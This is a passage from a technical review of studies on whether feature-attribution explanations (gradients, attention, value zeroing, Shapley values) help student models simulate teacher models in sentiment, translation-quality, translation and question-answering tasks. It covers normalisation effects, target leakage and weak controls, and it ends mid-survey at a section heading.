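On this task, gradient × input and integrated gradients always make students worse, but gradient norm does not. Fernandes and colleagues remark on how well gradient norm does, yet a few sentences later they write that gradient explanations always make students worse.

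Gradient norm's result at 4,200 translations is unstable. Its interquartile range implies that two of the five students scored 0.7117 or less, well below the control, while the other three scored 0.8535 or more. The paper marks this result as an improvement, although its range overlaps the control's. At the other two budgets, gradient norm's range lies clearly above the control's.

This task is a better test of whether students learn the teacher rather than the task. The teacher's scores correlate only 0.63 with the experts', so a student that reproduced the experts' scores perfectly would also correlate only 0.63 with the teacher. Every student result in the table is higher. The rise from 0.77 to 0.82 or 0.85 must therefore come from students learning something specific to this teacher, including mistakes it makes consistently, rather than from their becoming better judges of translations.

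Across the three tasks and nine budgets, all-layer attention always ranks first or second among the fixed explainers, with a range above the control's. Integrated gradients, which ranked second overall in the earlier study, falls below the control in eight of the nine cases.

### How raw scores become a training target

The explainers may perform differently in the two studies because the students received the scores in different forms. Pruthi and colleagues gave the top 10% of tokens equal weight, whereas Fernandes and colleagues applied softmax to the raw scores of all tokens, including gradient scores, and trained the student's attention to match the resulting distribution.

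Softmax treats negative attribution scores differently from top-k% highlighting. Suppose three words of a translation have attribution scores of 2, 0 and −2, because one raises the teacher's quality score, one has no effect and one lowers it. Highlighting only the top word leaves the other two unmarked. Softmax gives the three words weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the student learns to attend less to the word that lowers the quality score than to the word that has no effect. In quality estimation, the words that lower the quality score should often be the translation errors.

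Gradient norm scores are never negative. If the method gave the two influential words 2 each and the neutral word 0, softmax would turn these into 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. This could explain why gradient norm helps with translations while the two signed methods do harm.

The size of the scores also matters. If one token in a 300-token review has a score of 0.05 and all the others have 0, softmax gives that token a weight of 0.0035, barely more than the even share of 0.0033. If all the scores were a hundred times larger, its weight would be 0.33. Top-k% highlighting would mark the same tokens in both cases because it depends only on the order of the scores. A gradient explainer with small raw scores would thus train the student to spread its attention almost evenly, even if the explainer ranked the tokens well.

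Fernandes and colleagues did not train students on random or perfectly even explanations, so some of gradient norm's gain on translations could come from spreading attention evenly. In the earlier study, random highlights, which push students toward even attention, did not help under attention regularization, but that study used a different task and different students.

The training method probably favored attention because every student learned through its own attention, even those given gradient explanations. No student used multitask learning, which could have checked whether attention benefited from matching the loss. Fernandes and colleagues also name only one pretrained model for each task, so the student and teacher probably started from the same weights. If so, each student head had a direct counterpart in the teacher, and the student could match the teacher's attention more easily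 than a model with a different architecture could.

The penalty for departing from the explanation had a weight of 5 for attention but only 0.2 for gradients, because Fernandes and colleagues found that smaller values worked better for gradients. Attention and gradients therefore didn't influence the student equally strongly, but the lower weight should have limited the harm from poor gradient explanations. With a weight of zero, they would have had no effect and the students would have matched the control. Students trained with integrated gradients still did worse than the control, so 0.2 was too high for explanations in this form, though they may still have contained something useful.

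Fernandes and colleagues also put integrated gradients at a disadvantage by approximating the integral with ten steps to save computation, whereas the earlier study used 50. Fewer steps can make the score less exact, as the saturated function in the first section showed. The size of the error in a real transformer depends on how sharply the gradient changes between the baseline and the input.

Fernandes and colleagues report no experiment with the top-k% cut restored. Omitting the cut is unlikely to explain attention's results, since students in the earlier study learned slightly better from the full attention weights than from the top 10%. Neither study made that comparison for gradients.

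### What counts as attention

The results for "attention" depend heavily on which heads go into it. With 2,000 reviews, students learned more from the last layer than from all layers, but on translations the last layer taught them nothing. Fernandes and colleagues calculate an attention explanation for an input of L tokens as

$$s^h=\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}(q_i^h)^\top K^h,\qquad E=\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}\lambda^h s^h\Big).$$

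Here $s^h$ holds the raw scores that head $h$ assigns to the tokens, averaged over all positions that attend to them. The coefficients $\lambda^h$ weight the heads and sum to one. In the fixed explainers, all included heads have the same coefficient.

The formula averages the heads' raw scores before applying softmax, so a single sharply focused head can have almost no effect on the result. Suppose one of ELECTRA's 48 heads gives one word in a 300-token review a raw score of 9.6 and every other token 0, and the remaining heads give all tokens 0. By itself, the first head would put 98% of its attention on that word.

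| How the heads are combined | Weight of the word |
|---|---|
| The focused head alone | 0.98 |
| Raw scores averaged over the last layer's 4 heads, if the focused head is one of them | 0.036 |
| Raw scores averaged over all 48 heads | 0.004 |
| Softmax for each head first, then an average over all 48 heads | 0.024 |
| Even attention | 0.003 |

Averaging over all attention heads can hide a head that identifies the important words. A different way of averaging makes that head about six times as visible.

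The student also has to combine its heads before the penalty can compare its attention with the explanation. It learns its own coefficients during training, and a normalization function then makes them positive or zero, with a sum of one. Fernandes and colleagues used *sparsemax*, which picks the closest such set of coefficients to the learned values z:

$$\text{sparsemax}(z)=\arg\min_{p}\lVert p-z\rVert_2 .$$

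For three heads with learned values of 1.0, 0.8 and −0.5, sparsemax gives coefficients of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Softmax gives 0.49, 0.40 and 0.11, and it can never reduce a head's coefficient to exactly 0.

Replacing sparsemax made a large difference on 4,200 translations. (*1.5-entmax* in the table is a compromise between sparsemax and softmax.)

| Explanations in training | Sparsemax | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | No normalization |
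|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0.7719 | 0.7719 | 0.7719 | 0.7719 |
| Attention, all layers | 0.8193 | 0.7345 | 0.7152 | 0.7781 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.7720 | 0.7697 | 0.7807 | 0.7768 |

Replacing sparsemax with softmax lowers all-layer attention from 0.8193 to 0.7345, which turns a gain of 0.047 into a loss of 0.037 and puts it behind last-layer attention. The teacher's explanations are an equal average over its heads under both functions, so the change must come from how the student weighted its own heads. Sparsemax lets the student exempt most heads from the penalty and leave them free for predicting the score, whereas with softmax the penalty applies to all 144.

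The table doesn't include gradient explainers. Students learned from them through the same weighted heads, so their results might also change, and the whole ranking on translations could depend on this one setting.

Fernandes and colleagues' new explainer uses the same formula but learns the teacher's head coefficients too. At each step, training adjusts them so that a student trained on the explanations will predict the teacher better on other examples. At 1,000 reviews, this raised simulation accuracy from 85.72% with equal coefficients to 92.56%. That gain of 6.8 points is larger than the 4.6-point gap between the best and worst fixed explainers at that budget. The learned explainer also did better than all-layer attention at every other budget and on both other tasks, although gradient norm did slightly better than the learned explainer on translations at 8,400 examples. The comparison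 is somewhat unfair because the coefficients were fitted to additional teacher-labeled examples that the fixed explainers did not use. But it shows that attention's place in a ranking depends on which heads the experimenters pick. Most coefficients ended at zero, and the remaining heads were in different layers for images than for translations.

Later methods also learn how to use the heads. In 2025, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted head coefficients to the effects of deleting text. They found that coefficients learned from one general dataset worked about as well on several tasks as coefficients learned for each task. *Learning to Explain* (2026) keeps the 12 heads of BERT's last layer separate and uses attention in both directions, from the classification token to each word and back. Neither method chooses its weights by how much a student learns.

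### Plausibility and student gains

Fernandes and colleagues also measured how well the explanations matched words that people had marked. Annotators had highlighted reasons in a separate set of movie reviews and marked errors in the translations. The score, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen marked word ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table compares AUC with the students' gains at the middle budgets.

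| Explainer | Reviews: AUC | Reviews: gain at 1,000 | Translations: AUC, source | Translations: AUC, target | Translations: gain at 4,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.65 | −0.5 | 0.67 | 0.59 | +0.082 |
| Gradient × input | 0.51 | −2.3 | 0.61 | 0.54 | −0.080 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | −1.7 | 0.62 | 0.53 | −0.063 |
| Attention, all layers | 0.68 | +2.3 | 0.62 | 0.59 | +0.047 |
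| Attention, last layer | 0.61 | −0.3 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.000 |

On reviews, the two orders differ only in that gradient norm and last-layer attention swap places, so τ is 0.8. The learned explainer has a plausibility of 0.73, higher than all five and close to the 0.75 of the best single head, which can be identified only by using human marks. Fernandes and colleagues take this as evidence that student gains are a good proxy for how closely explanations resemble human ones. But the agreement holds only at the larger budgets. At 500 reviews, τ between plausibility and the student ranking is −0.2, though that budget also has the most suspect numbers.

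The match on reviews may only mean that plausible explanations taught students the task. Translations are more informative because better judgment alone could not produce the gains there. Gradient norm is the most plausible fixed explainer on that task and also has the largest gain at 4,200 examples. The other methods' effects on students follow plausibility less closely. Integrated gradients and all-layer attention are equally plausible on the source sentence, but integrated gradients lowers the student's correlation by 0.063, while all-layer attention raises it by 0.047. Last-layer attention is the least plausible, yet its students do no worse than the control.

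The translation scores also cast doubt on the idea that softmax taught students to ignore errors. If gradient × input and integrated gradients usually gave translation errors the lowest scores, their AUC should be below 0.5, but on the translated sentence it is 0.54 and 0.53, slightly above chance. Negative scores may still have done harm in some sentences, but they probably don't account for the whole loss. The integrated gradients in this test were more precise than those the students learned from, because Fernandes and colleagues used 50 steps to measure plausibility.

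The images have no human marks, so three volunteers ranked four unlabeled explanations of each picture by how closely each matched the way they would explain a similar decision. The learned explainer came first and all-layer attention second, followed by integrated gradients and gradient × input, which were too close to separate. The image students also did better with all-layer attention than with either gradient method, but the human ranking comes from only three people, all acquaintances of the researchers.

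## Attribution maps fed into the attention of translation models

Fernandes and colleagues' translation teacher gave each translation a single score. A model that generates translations produces one token after another, and each may depend on different parts of the source sentence. Its explanation is therefore a table, the *attribution map*, with a row for each source token and a column for each token of the translation. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attribution methods by putting such maps directly into the attention of student models. These students also received the maps at test time, when Pruthi and colleagues withheld explanations from theirs.

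The students learned to translate into English from German, French and Arabic, with 220,000 sentence pairs for each language. The attribution maps came from two teachers, Marian-MT and mBART. Marian-MT has a separate model for each language pair, with about 74 million parameters, while mBART is a multilingual model with 610 million. The students had Marian-MT's architecture but were trained from scratch. In the main experiment, they had to reproduce human translations rather than the teacher's, so their scores don't measure how well they predicted the teacher. A second experiment used Marian-MT's translations as the target.

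Two good translations of a sentence rarely match word for word, so the study scores students with BLEU, which measures partial overlap with a reference translation:

$$\text{BLEU}=100\cdot\min\big(1,\,e^{1-r/c}\big)\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}.$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of n-word sequences in the student's output that also occur in the reference, and c and r are the lengths of the output and the reference. The factor with r and c penalizes outputs that are too short.

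In one of the paper's examples, the reference was "I thought that would be the end of it." and a student wrote "I thought it would be the end of it." Counting the period as a word, the student matched 9 of 10 single words (the reference has only one "it"), 7 of 9 pairs, 5 of 8 triples and 4 of 7 sequences of four. The product of these four fractions is 0.25, and its fourth root is 0.707, so BLEU is 70.7. The control student, which had no map, wrote "I thought it was finished." That is also a reasonable translation of the German sentence, but it scored only 9.9.

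### Value zeroing and two gradient methods

Five of the eight methods also appeared in the movie-review study: attention weights, gradient norm (which the paper calls saliency), gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

*Layer gradient × activation* applies gradient × input to a hidden layer, multiplying each activation by the derivative of the output with respect to it. In the first layer, the method would give the same scores as gradient × input, so Nourbakhsh and colleagues used the last layer of the encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence.

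*GradientSHAP* is a randomized variant of integrated gradients. It repeatedly adds a little noise to the input, draws a random baseline, and calculates the gradient at a random point on the line between them. It then averages the results.

*Value zeroing* comes from Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*. To find out how much position i depends on token j, it takes j's value vector, the information that other positions draw from j through attention, replaces it with zeros in every head and recalculates the layer's output at i. The score is the cosine distance between the new output $\tilde x_i^{\neg j}$ and the original one $\tilde x_i$:

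$$C_{ij}=1-\cos\big(\tilde x_i^{\neg j},\,\tilde x_i\big).$$

Value zeroing leaves the queries and keys unchanged. Removing the token from the input would change them, and therefore the attention among all the other tokens, so the result would no longer describe the original computation. Mohebbi and colleagues tested the method on sentences such as "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", where "pictures" determines whether the missing word is "do" or "does". Value zeroing gave such cue words more weight than the attention-based scores did, and raw attention did worse than random scores. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) extended the method to the kind of scores a translation map needs, which are between an encoder and a decoder, the half of the model that writes the output.

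Nourbakhsh and colleagues class value zeroing as a perturbation method, like LIME, which gave most students little help on movie reviews. But the two methods have little else in common. Unlike LIME, value zeroing leaves the text intact and measures the effect on a single layer's output. If position i gives token j almost no attention, zeroing j's value vector changes that output very little, so value zeroing stays close to the attention weights while correcting for what the value vectors contain. LIME would have been too slow to run on this many sentences, so its rank on this task is unknown.

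*Quantifying the Overlap* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, supports the similarity to attention. It kept only the highest score in each row of a map. Attention and value zeroing agreed on 57 to 67% of these entries, while attention and gradient norm agreed on 22 to 25%.

### Four ways to combine a map with attention

Gradient methods produce a vector for each pair of source and target tokens. In the 2026 study, Nourbakhsh and colleagues used the vector's length as the score, which discards its sign, and then rescaled each column of the map to run from 0 to 1. This avoids the problems softmax can cause with negative scores, but it also removes much of the difference between gradient norm and gradient × input.

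They combined the rescaled map E with the student's raw attention scores A in four ways, each time before softmax turned the scores into weights. The table shows an invented example with three source tokens, student scores of 2, 1 and −1, and map values of 0, 1 and 0.5.

| Operation | Combined score | Weight of token 1 | Weight of token 2 | Weight of token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | A | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
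| Add | A + E | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Multiply | A × E | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Average | (A + E)/2 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Replace | E | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

The paper describes multiplication as a gate that suppresses tokens with map values near zero. This is only partly right, because a token with a score of zero still gets some weight after softmax. Token 3 even gains attention, since multiplying its negative score by 0.5 moves it closer to zero.

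Multiplication nevertheless gives a map the most influence. Map values differ by at most 1, so adding the map can change the ratio between two tokens' attention weights by at most a factor of e, or about 2.7. With averaging, the limit is 1.65. With replacement, a token with a map value of 1 in a 30-token sentence gets only 9% of the attention even if all the others have 0. With multiplication, the student can learn larger scores, which make its attention follow the map more closely. If the student's score for every token in that 30-token sentence is 10, the token with a map value of 1 gets more than 99% of the attention.

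The results fit this account. For every method and language pair, multiplication in the encoder produced the highest BLEU, and averaging almost always produced the lowest.

### Attention and value zeroing lead in the encoder

The table gives BLEU with multiplication in the encoder's attention. The last column is the average gain over the control.

| Map | Marian-MT, German | Marian-MT, French | Marian-MT, Arabic | mBART, German | mBART, French | mBART, Arabic | Average gain |
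|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 | 26.1 | 27.1 | 40.7 | |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 | 51.4 | 63.0 | 74.4 | +28.3 |
| Attention weights | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 39.0 | 59.7 | 73.4 | +25.5 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 37.7 | 42.1 | 57.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 | 59.5 | +14.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 28.8 | 37.5 | 53.5 | +10.4 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 37.7 | 54.2 | 28.4 | 38.2 | 54.2 | +9.9 |
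| Gradient norm | 33.8 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 28.4 | 38.0 | 54.5 | +9.9 |
| Gradient × input | 33.7 | 37.6 | 54.1 | 28.2 | 37.5 | 53.7 | +9.6 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 33.5 | 48.1 | 24.9 | 32.7 | 48.3 | +4.9 |

Attention and value zeroing are the top two methods in every column, layer gradient × activation is always third, and GradientSHAP is always last. Integrated gradients is fourth in most columns but falls to seventh with mBART's Arabic maps. The order of the four middle methods means little, because they differ by less than one point on average and the study reports only one score per setting, with no measure of spread.

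The choice of layer seems to matter more than the choice among those four. Moving gradient × input to the end of the encoder raises the average gain from 9.6 to 14.1 points. Nourbakhsh and colleagues did not test integrated gradients or DeepLIFT at the later layer. They also averaged attention and value zeroing over all layers, so the two leading methods drew on parts of the teacher that the other gradient methods did not. They list this coarse choice of layers as a limitation.

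GradientSHAP may have come last because of its randomness, since it otherwise resembles integrated gradients. A map computed from a few random points could easily rank the wrong source token highest.

### Where the leading methods fail

Attention's high rank with mBART depends on multiplication. The left half of the next table shows the change in BLEU when students receive mBART's German–English maps in the encoder. The right half shows the change for the same language pair when students receive Marian-MT's maps in the *cross-attention*, which gives the decoder access to the source sentence as it generates the translation.

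| Map | Encoder, mBART: add | Multiply | Average | Replace | Cross-attention, Marian-MT: add | Multiply | Average | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | +17.3 | +25.3 | +14.3 | +15.3 | −1.9 | −1.1 | −2.8 | −4.8 |
| Attention weights | −1.1 | +12.9 | −1.9 | −1.4 | −8.9 | −0.2 | −5.8 | −10.1 |
| Layer gradient × activation | +3.8 | +6.2 | −1.5 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +2.8 | +0.2 | −3.2 |
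| Integrated gradients | 0.0 | +2.7 | −2.6 | +0.1 | −1.0 | +2.6 | −2.0 | −2.9 |
| GradientSHAP | −2.8 | −1.2 | −3.5 | −2.2 | −3.4 | −4.1 | −3.5 | −7.6 |

In the encoder, students given attention maps score below the control under three of the four operations. With French and Arabic, they stay above the control, but most other methods do better. Across the three languages, mBART's attention ranks sixth or seventh of eight whenever students add the map or replace their own scores with it. The paper's overall ranking puts attention second for mBART, but it ranks that high only under multiplication.

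Nourbakhsh and colleagues trace the failure to the last source token, to which mBART's attention gives high scores whatever the target token is. After rescaling, this token has a value near 1 and the informative tokens are all near 0. Suppose two of them have values of 0.10 and 0.02. Adding the map changes the ratio of their weights by only 8%, but if the student multiplies both values by a score of 40, the ratio becomes about 25. The student can also learn a low score for the last token to cancel its advantage. Value zeroing avoids the problem in the map itself, because it gives a low score to a token that draws much attention but contributes little.

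Feeding Marian-MT's attention maps into the student's cross-attention lowers BLEU in all 12 combinations of language and operation, and value zeroing lowers it in 10. Integrated gradients has the largest gain, 4.7 points for French under multiplication. If attention led merely because its format matches the student's attention, it should do well in cross-attention, where the match is closest because cross-attention already links source tokens to target tokens.

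The Arabic cross-attention results look unreliable. Under averaging, six quite different methods all score 35.2 or 35.3, while gradient norm and value zeroing score 41.7 and 40.5. The six runs seem more likely to share a fault than their maps are to have the same effect.

The paper suggests that the general failure occurs because the student's translation drifts away from the human reference. The map's fifth column corresponds to the reference's fifth token, so if the student has already written something different, that column directs its attention to the wrong place. This explanation points to a much larger problem with the gains in the encoder.

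### The map depends on the translation to be predicted

The teacher calculates each map from both the source sentence and a translation. In the main experiment, that translation is the human reference, in both training and testing. The student therefore receives a map calculated from the sentence it has to produce, and the map can reveal that sentence's length, its word order and which source words it leaves out.

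The German example from earlier shows how this might work. The human reference has nine words, and the control wrote five. Of the eight students with Marian-MT's maps, seven wrote nine words and one wrote eight. In the second experiment, the target for the same German sentence was Marian-MT's translation, "I thought it was over." All eight students with maps for that target wrote five words. One sentence is weak evidence, and the students in the two experiments had trained on different translations, but these lengths are what one would expect if the maps reveal the length of the target.

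Much of the rise from 27.1 to 63.0 BLEU with mBART's value-zeroing maps for French could therefore come from the student learning which of many acceptable translations the human translator chose. The rise does not mean that value zeroing more than doubled the student's ability to translate.

The paper calls this an *oracle setting*, in which explanations may depend on the true translation, and treats the scores as relative indicators of explanation quality rather than ordinary test results. It describes the maps as a memory from which the student can reconstruct the target. It also suggests that they work in the encoder because information about later words becomes available to the whole sentence.

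That defense answers the objection that the results exaggerate how well the students translate, but it does not justify the ranking. Comparing the methods is fair only if their maps leak the target equally. A method whose scores happen to make the target easier to recover will rank higher, whether or not it reflects the teacher's computation.

The group's earlier results show how serious this is. In 2025, Nourbakhsh and colleagues also built maps without a teacher. They labeled every source and target word with its part of speech and entered a 1 for each source-target pair whose labels matched. The student received this map in both training and testing, just as it received the attribution maps. In this study, the attribution maps contained only ones and zeros.

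| Map | French–English | Spanish–Italian | German–English | English–Danish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 28.8 | 29.1 | 16.9 | 13.9 |
| Gradient norm | 30.0 | 29.1 | 16.7 | 15.4 |
| Attention weights | 40.0 | 36.7 | 22.4 | 38.7 |
| Value zeroing | 40.0 | 38.4 | 23.7 | 26.4 |
| Matching parts of speech | 43.5 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 21.9 |

For two of the four language pairs, the part-of-speech map beats every attribution method. The map cannot be faithful to a teacher because it is made without one, but it gives the student the positions of the nouns and verbs in the reference translation. The test therefore does not measure how well maps explain a teacher.

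The 2026 study included two controls, random maps and nearly diagonal ones, and both lowered BLEU by 2 to 4 points. These results show that a map has to contain something meaningful to help. If the controls had the same dimensions as the real maps, the results also suggest that knowing the length of the translation is not enough by itself. But neither control contains information about the target words, so they can't be used to distinguish a faithful map from one that leaks this information. The part-of-speech map would have been a more useful control.

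Withholding the maps at test time would remove the leak, and the 2025 paper lists this as future work. Results from another setting suggest that the gains might then shrink greatly. In *Evaluating distillation methods for data-efficient syntax learning*, Yamakoshi, Griffiths and colleagues trained small language models to match a teacher's attention and found minimal benefit, even on tests of syntax, while training on the teacher's output probabilities helped dramatically. Their students were GPT-2 models, not translation models, so this evidence is only suggestive.

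### Predicting the teacher's own translations

The second experiment is closer to simulation because the students had to reproduce Marian-MT's own translation of each source sentence. Nourbakhsh and colleagues calculated the maps for that translation. Without maps, students already scored 54.6 BLEU for German, 53.4 for French and 59.5 for Arabic, roughly 19 to 29 points higher than against the human translations. A machine's translations are evidently easier for a model of the same architecture to predict.

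With multiplication in the encoder, attention and value zeroing tie for the largest average gain across the three languages, at 24.2 points. Layer gradient × activation follows with 18.2, integrated gradients with 16.0, gradient norm with 15.1, DeepLIFT with 11.6, gradient × input with 11.3 and GradientSHAP with 5.9. The order is nearly the same as with human translations.

In the first experiment, the maps explained translations that the teacher might never have produced. This experiment fixes that problem, but the leak remains because the test maps now depend on the teacher's output, which is what the student has to predict, as in Treviso and Martins' communication game.

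The French results also cast doubt on the precision of the scores. Gradient norm reaches 73.4 and gradient × input only 62.2, although the two are within a point of each other in every other multiplication result in the encoder. When students add the map, gradient norm gains 0.2 points and integrated gradients gains 17.3. Differences this large suggest some students got stuck during training, which repeated runs would have revealed.

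### Maps that a transformer can reproduce

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also suggest that the ranking may arise because students gain most from maps that resemble what a transformer can produce itself. To test this, they trained a small transformer, the *Attributor*, to reproduce each method's maps from the source sentence and its translation. They checked how often it found the three highest-scoring source tokens for each target token.

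Across the eight methods with Marian-MT's maps and human translations, this overlap correlated with the students' BLEU at 0.88 to 0.97, depending on the language and operation. BLEU correlated much less, at 0.27 to 0.56, with how closely the Attributor matched the whole distribution of scores. A student may therefore need only the few most important source tokens for each target token, and a map that ranks those consistently would help most.

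Each correlation is calculated from only eight methods, and other causes could produce the same pattern. If GradientSHAP's maps are mostly noise, no model could reproduce them and no student could use them. Leakage could also explain the pattern, because a map that follows predictably from the source and the translation encodes the translation well. In either case, a high overlap would not mean that the teacher relied on the marked tokens.

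A map that is easy to reproduce doesn't necessarily help the student, either. The Attributor reproduced mBART's attention maps most accurately, because the last source token consistently has the highest score, but these maps ranked sixth or seventh when students added them to their own attention.

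## Attributions put into words for question-answering language models

The translation students received attributions as numbers inside their attention. One can also write an attribution in plain English, so that any language model can read it. Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth did this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) for three teachers that answer questions about a passage: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

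The questions come from SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages that includes questions the passages don't answer. They form 1,204 pairs, each with an original question and a follow-up about the same passage. In one pair, the original question is what the Islamic State proclaimed itself in 2015, which has no answer because the passage gives the year as 2014. The follow-up is what type of group it is. The teacher answers both questions, and the simulator predicts the teacher's follow-up answer using an explanation of only the original answer. This prevents the direct leak in the translation experiments, where the maps depended on the sentence to be predicted. But an explanation can still quote a part of the passage that answers the follow-up question.

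The attributions come from MExGen, a perturbation method for models that generate text. It removes parts of the passage and records how probable the teacher's original answer remains. Hong and Roth used it with L-SHAP, an approximation of *Shapley values*. With n parts in the set N, and F(S) as the probability of the answer when only the parts in S remain, the Shapley value of part i is

$$a_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[F(S\cup\{i\})-F(S)\big].$$

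Suppose a passage has two sentences, A and B. The answer has a probability of 0.9 with both, 0.8 with only A, 0.3 with only B and 0.1 with neither. Adding A raises the probability by 0.7 if B is absent and by 0.6 if B is present, so A scores the average, 0.65. By the same calculation, B scores 0.15. The number of sets to consider doubles with every added part, so L-SHAP saves time by considering only sets of neighboring parts.

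MExGen scored whole sentences first, then the words within the highest-scoring sentence. Fixed templates turned the results into explanations. For the question of who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805, the token template names "Arthur" as the most important token. The sentence template quotes the full sentence, which also mentions an invention that Arthur Woolf made in 1804. A hybrid template gives both.

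### A sentence helps the judge, a token does not

One of the two simulators, the *judge*, is the language model GPT-5-mini, which reads the explanation in its prompt and receives no training. The table shows how much each explanation raised exact match, the percentage of follow-up questions on which the judge's prediction was identical to the teacher's answer. It also includes explanations the teachers wrote themselves, either after answering or as a *chain of thought*, which is step-by-step reasoning written before the answer.

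| Explanation | Average words (Llama-3) | Llama-3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | 36 | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Top sentence and token | 45 | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Top token | 10 | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Top sentence and token, rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 31 | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Teacher's explanation after answering | 26 | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Teacher's chain of thought | 31 | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

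With Llama-3 as the teacher, showing the judge the top sentence corrected 265 of its predictions and made 61 correct ones wrong. The standard error of the gain is about 1.4 points, too small for chance to explain the gain. Showing the top token had no measurable effect, correcting 58 predictions and making 62 correct ones wrong.

Showing the judge a randomly chosen sentence from the passage raised exact match by 4.5 points, about a quarter of the gain from MExGen's top sentence. MExGen's choice of sentence accounts for the other 12.5 points. Hong and Roth ran this control only for Llama-3.

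The sentence is among the most useful explanations and the token is useless, even though both come from the same attribution method applied to the same answer. In both of the paper's printed examples, the top token is part of the teacher's answer ("Arthur" in "Arthur Woolf", "pseudo" in "pseudo-sciences"). The judge already has that answer, so the token adds no information. The quoted sentence adds about 29 words from the passage. The comparison therefore changes the amount of text as well as the unit, whereas top-k% highlighting would have kept the amount equal.

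The amount of text only partly explains the gains. The hybrid template contains the whole top sentence, yet with Llama-3 it produced only about half the gain. The rewritten version, which was meant to be more fluent, lost most of the gain. For the engine question, the rewrite kept the 1805 patent but dropped the 1804 invention, so it explains the original answer more neatly but is less useful for answering a question about 1804.

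The size of these effects also depends on the judge. With DeepSeek-R1 instead of GPT-5-mini, the top sentence raised exact match for Llama-3 by only 3.9 points, the same as the hybrid template. Chain of thought still raised it by 17.9 points. When both judges read the top sentence, they made the same prediction for only 29% of the follow-up questions.

### The judge's prompts leave out the passage

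Hong and Roth define the judge's input as including the passage, but the prompts they print contain only the two questions, the teacher's original answer and any explanation. One of their examples is consistent with the printed prompts. Without an explanation, the judge answered 1890 when asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, whereas the teacher had declined to answer. The teacher's chain of thought for the original question stated that the passage does not mention this office, and the judge predicted no answer when given that chain of thought.

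If the judge never saw the passage, its gain from an explanation largely measures how much useful passage text the explanation contains. That would also explain why MExGen's sentence beats a random one. SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions were written to resemble answerable ones, so two questions about a passage may well concern the same sentence. The sentence that shares the most words with the original question, which can be found without access to the teacher, would have been a harder control than a random sentence.

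Hong and Roth tested how large this general help can be by giving the judge one model's chain of thought and asking it to predict another model's answers. The table gives the gains in exact match.

| Reasoning written by | Predicting Llama-3 | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | +24.0 | +16.3 | +20.1 |
| Mistral | +19.0 | +18.4 | +21.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | +22.8 | +17.4 | +22.3 |

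A model's own reasoning is always the most useful for predicting it, but by a small margin. The average gain is 21.5 points with its own reasoning and 19.6 with another model's, so about nine tenths of the benefit does not depend on which model wrote the reasoning. Hong and Roth also conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task.

### The unit can reverse the order of methods

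Hong and Roth used only one attribution method, so their results can't show whether the choice of unit affects a ranking of methods. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) varied both the method and the unit. Its teachers were classifiers that compare two texts. They decide whether one sentence follows from another on SNLI, and whether evidence supports a claim on FEVER.

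They used Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients to score single tokens, pairs of tokens (one from each text) and pairs of longer spans. An algorithm formed the spans by grouping strongly linked tokens. Explanations of all three types covered the same number of tokens. The students had the teacher's architecture and received the explanations as symbols inserted around the marked words. The table shows gains in F1 over a student without explanations, with BERT as both teacher and student.

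| Unit | SNLI: Shapley | SNLI: attention | SNLI: integrated gradients | FEVER: Shapley | FEVER: attention | FEVER: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | +2.7 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +3.9 | +2.2 | +1.7 |
| Token pairs | +1.9 | +0.6 | +1.1 | +2.6 | +3.9 | +4.3 |
| Span pairs | +3.2 | +2.0 | +4.2 | +3.8 | +5.2 | +5.1 |

On FEVER, replacing tokens with token pairs reverses the order of the three methods. For integrated gradients, changing the unit raises the gain from 1.7 to 5.1 points. The best and worst methods for single tokens are 2.2 points apart, so on this dataset the unit matters at least as much as the method. Spans help most in five of the six columns, even though the same number of tokens is marked.

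Part of the reversal may arise because scoring pairs requires a different calculation from scoring single tokens. The pairwise counterpart of integrated gradients, for example, attributes the output to links between tokens in the attention maps instead of to the tokens' embeddings. The presentation of the explanation also matters. When Sun and colleagues appended the marked tokens to the end of the text, integrated gradients' gain for single tokens on SNLI rose from 1.3 to 3.7 points, and the method moved from second place to first.

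These students also received explanations at test time, so some of their gains may reflect leakage. Sun and colleagues consider test-time explanations safe because the marks add no words to the input, but the trivial explanation described earlier leaks the label through the position of its marks alone.

### Students trained to write the explanation

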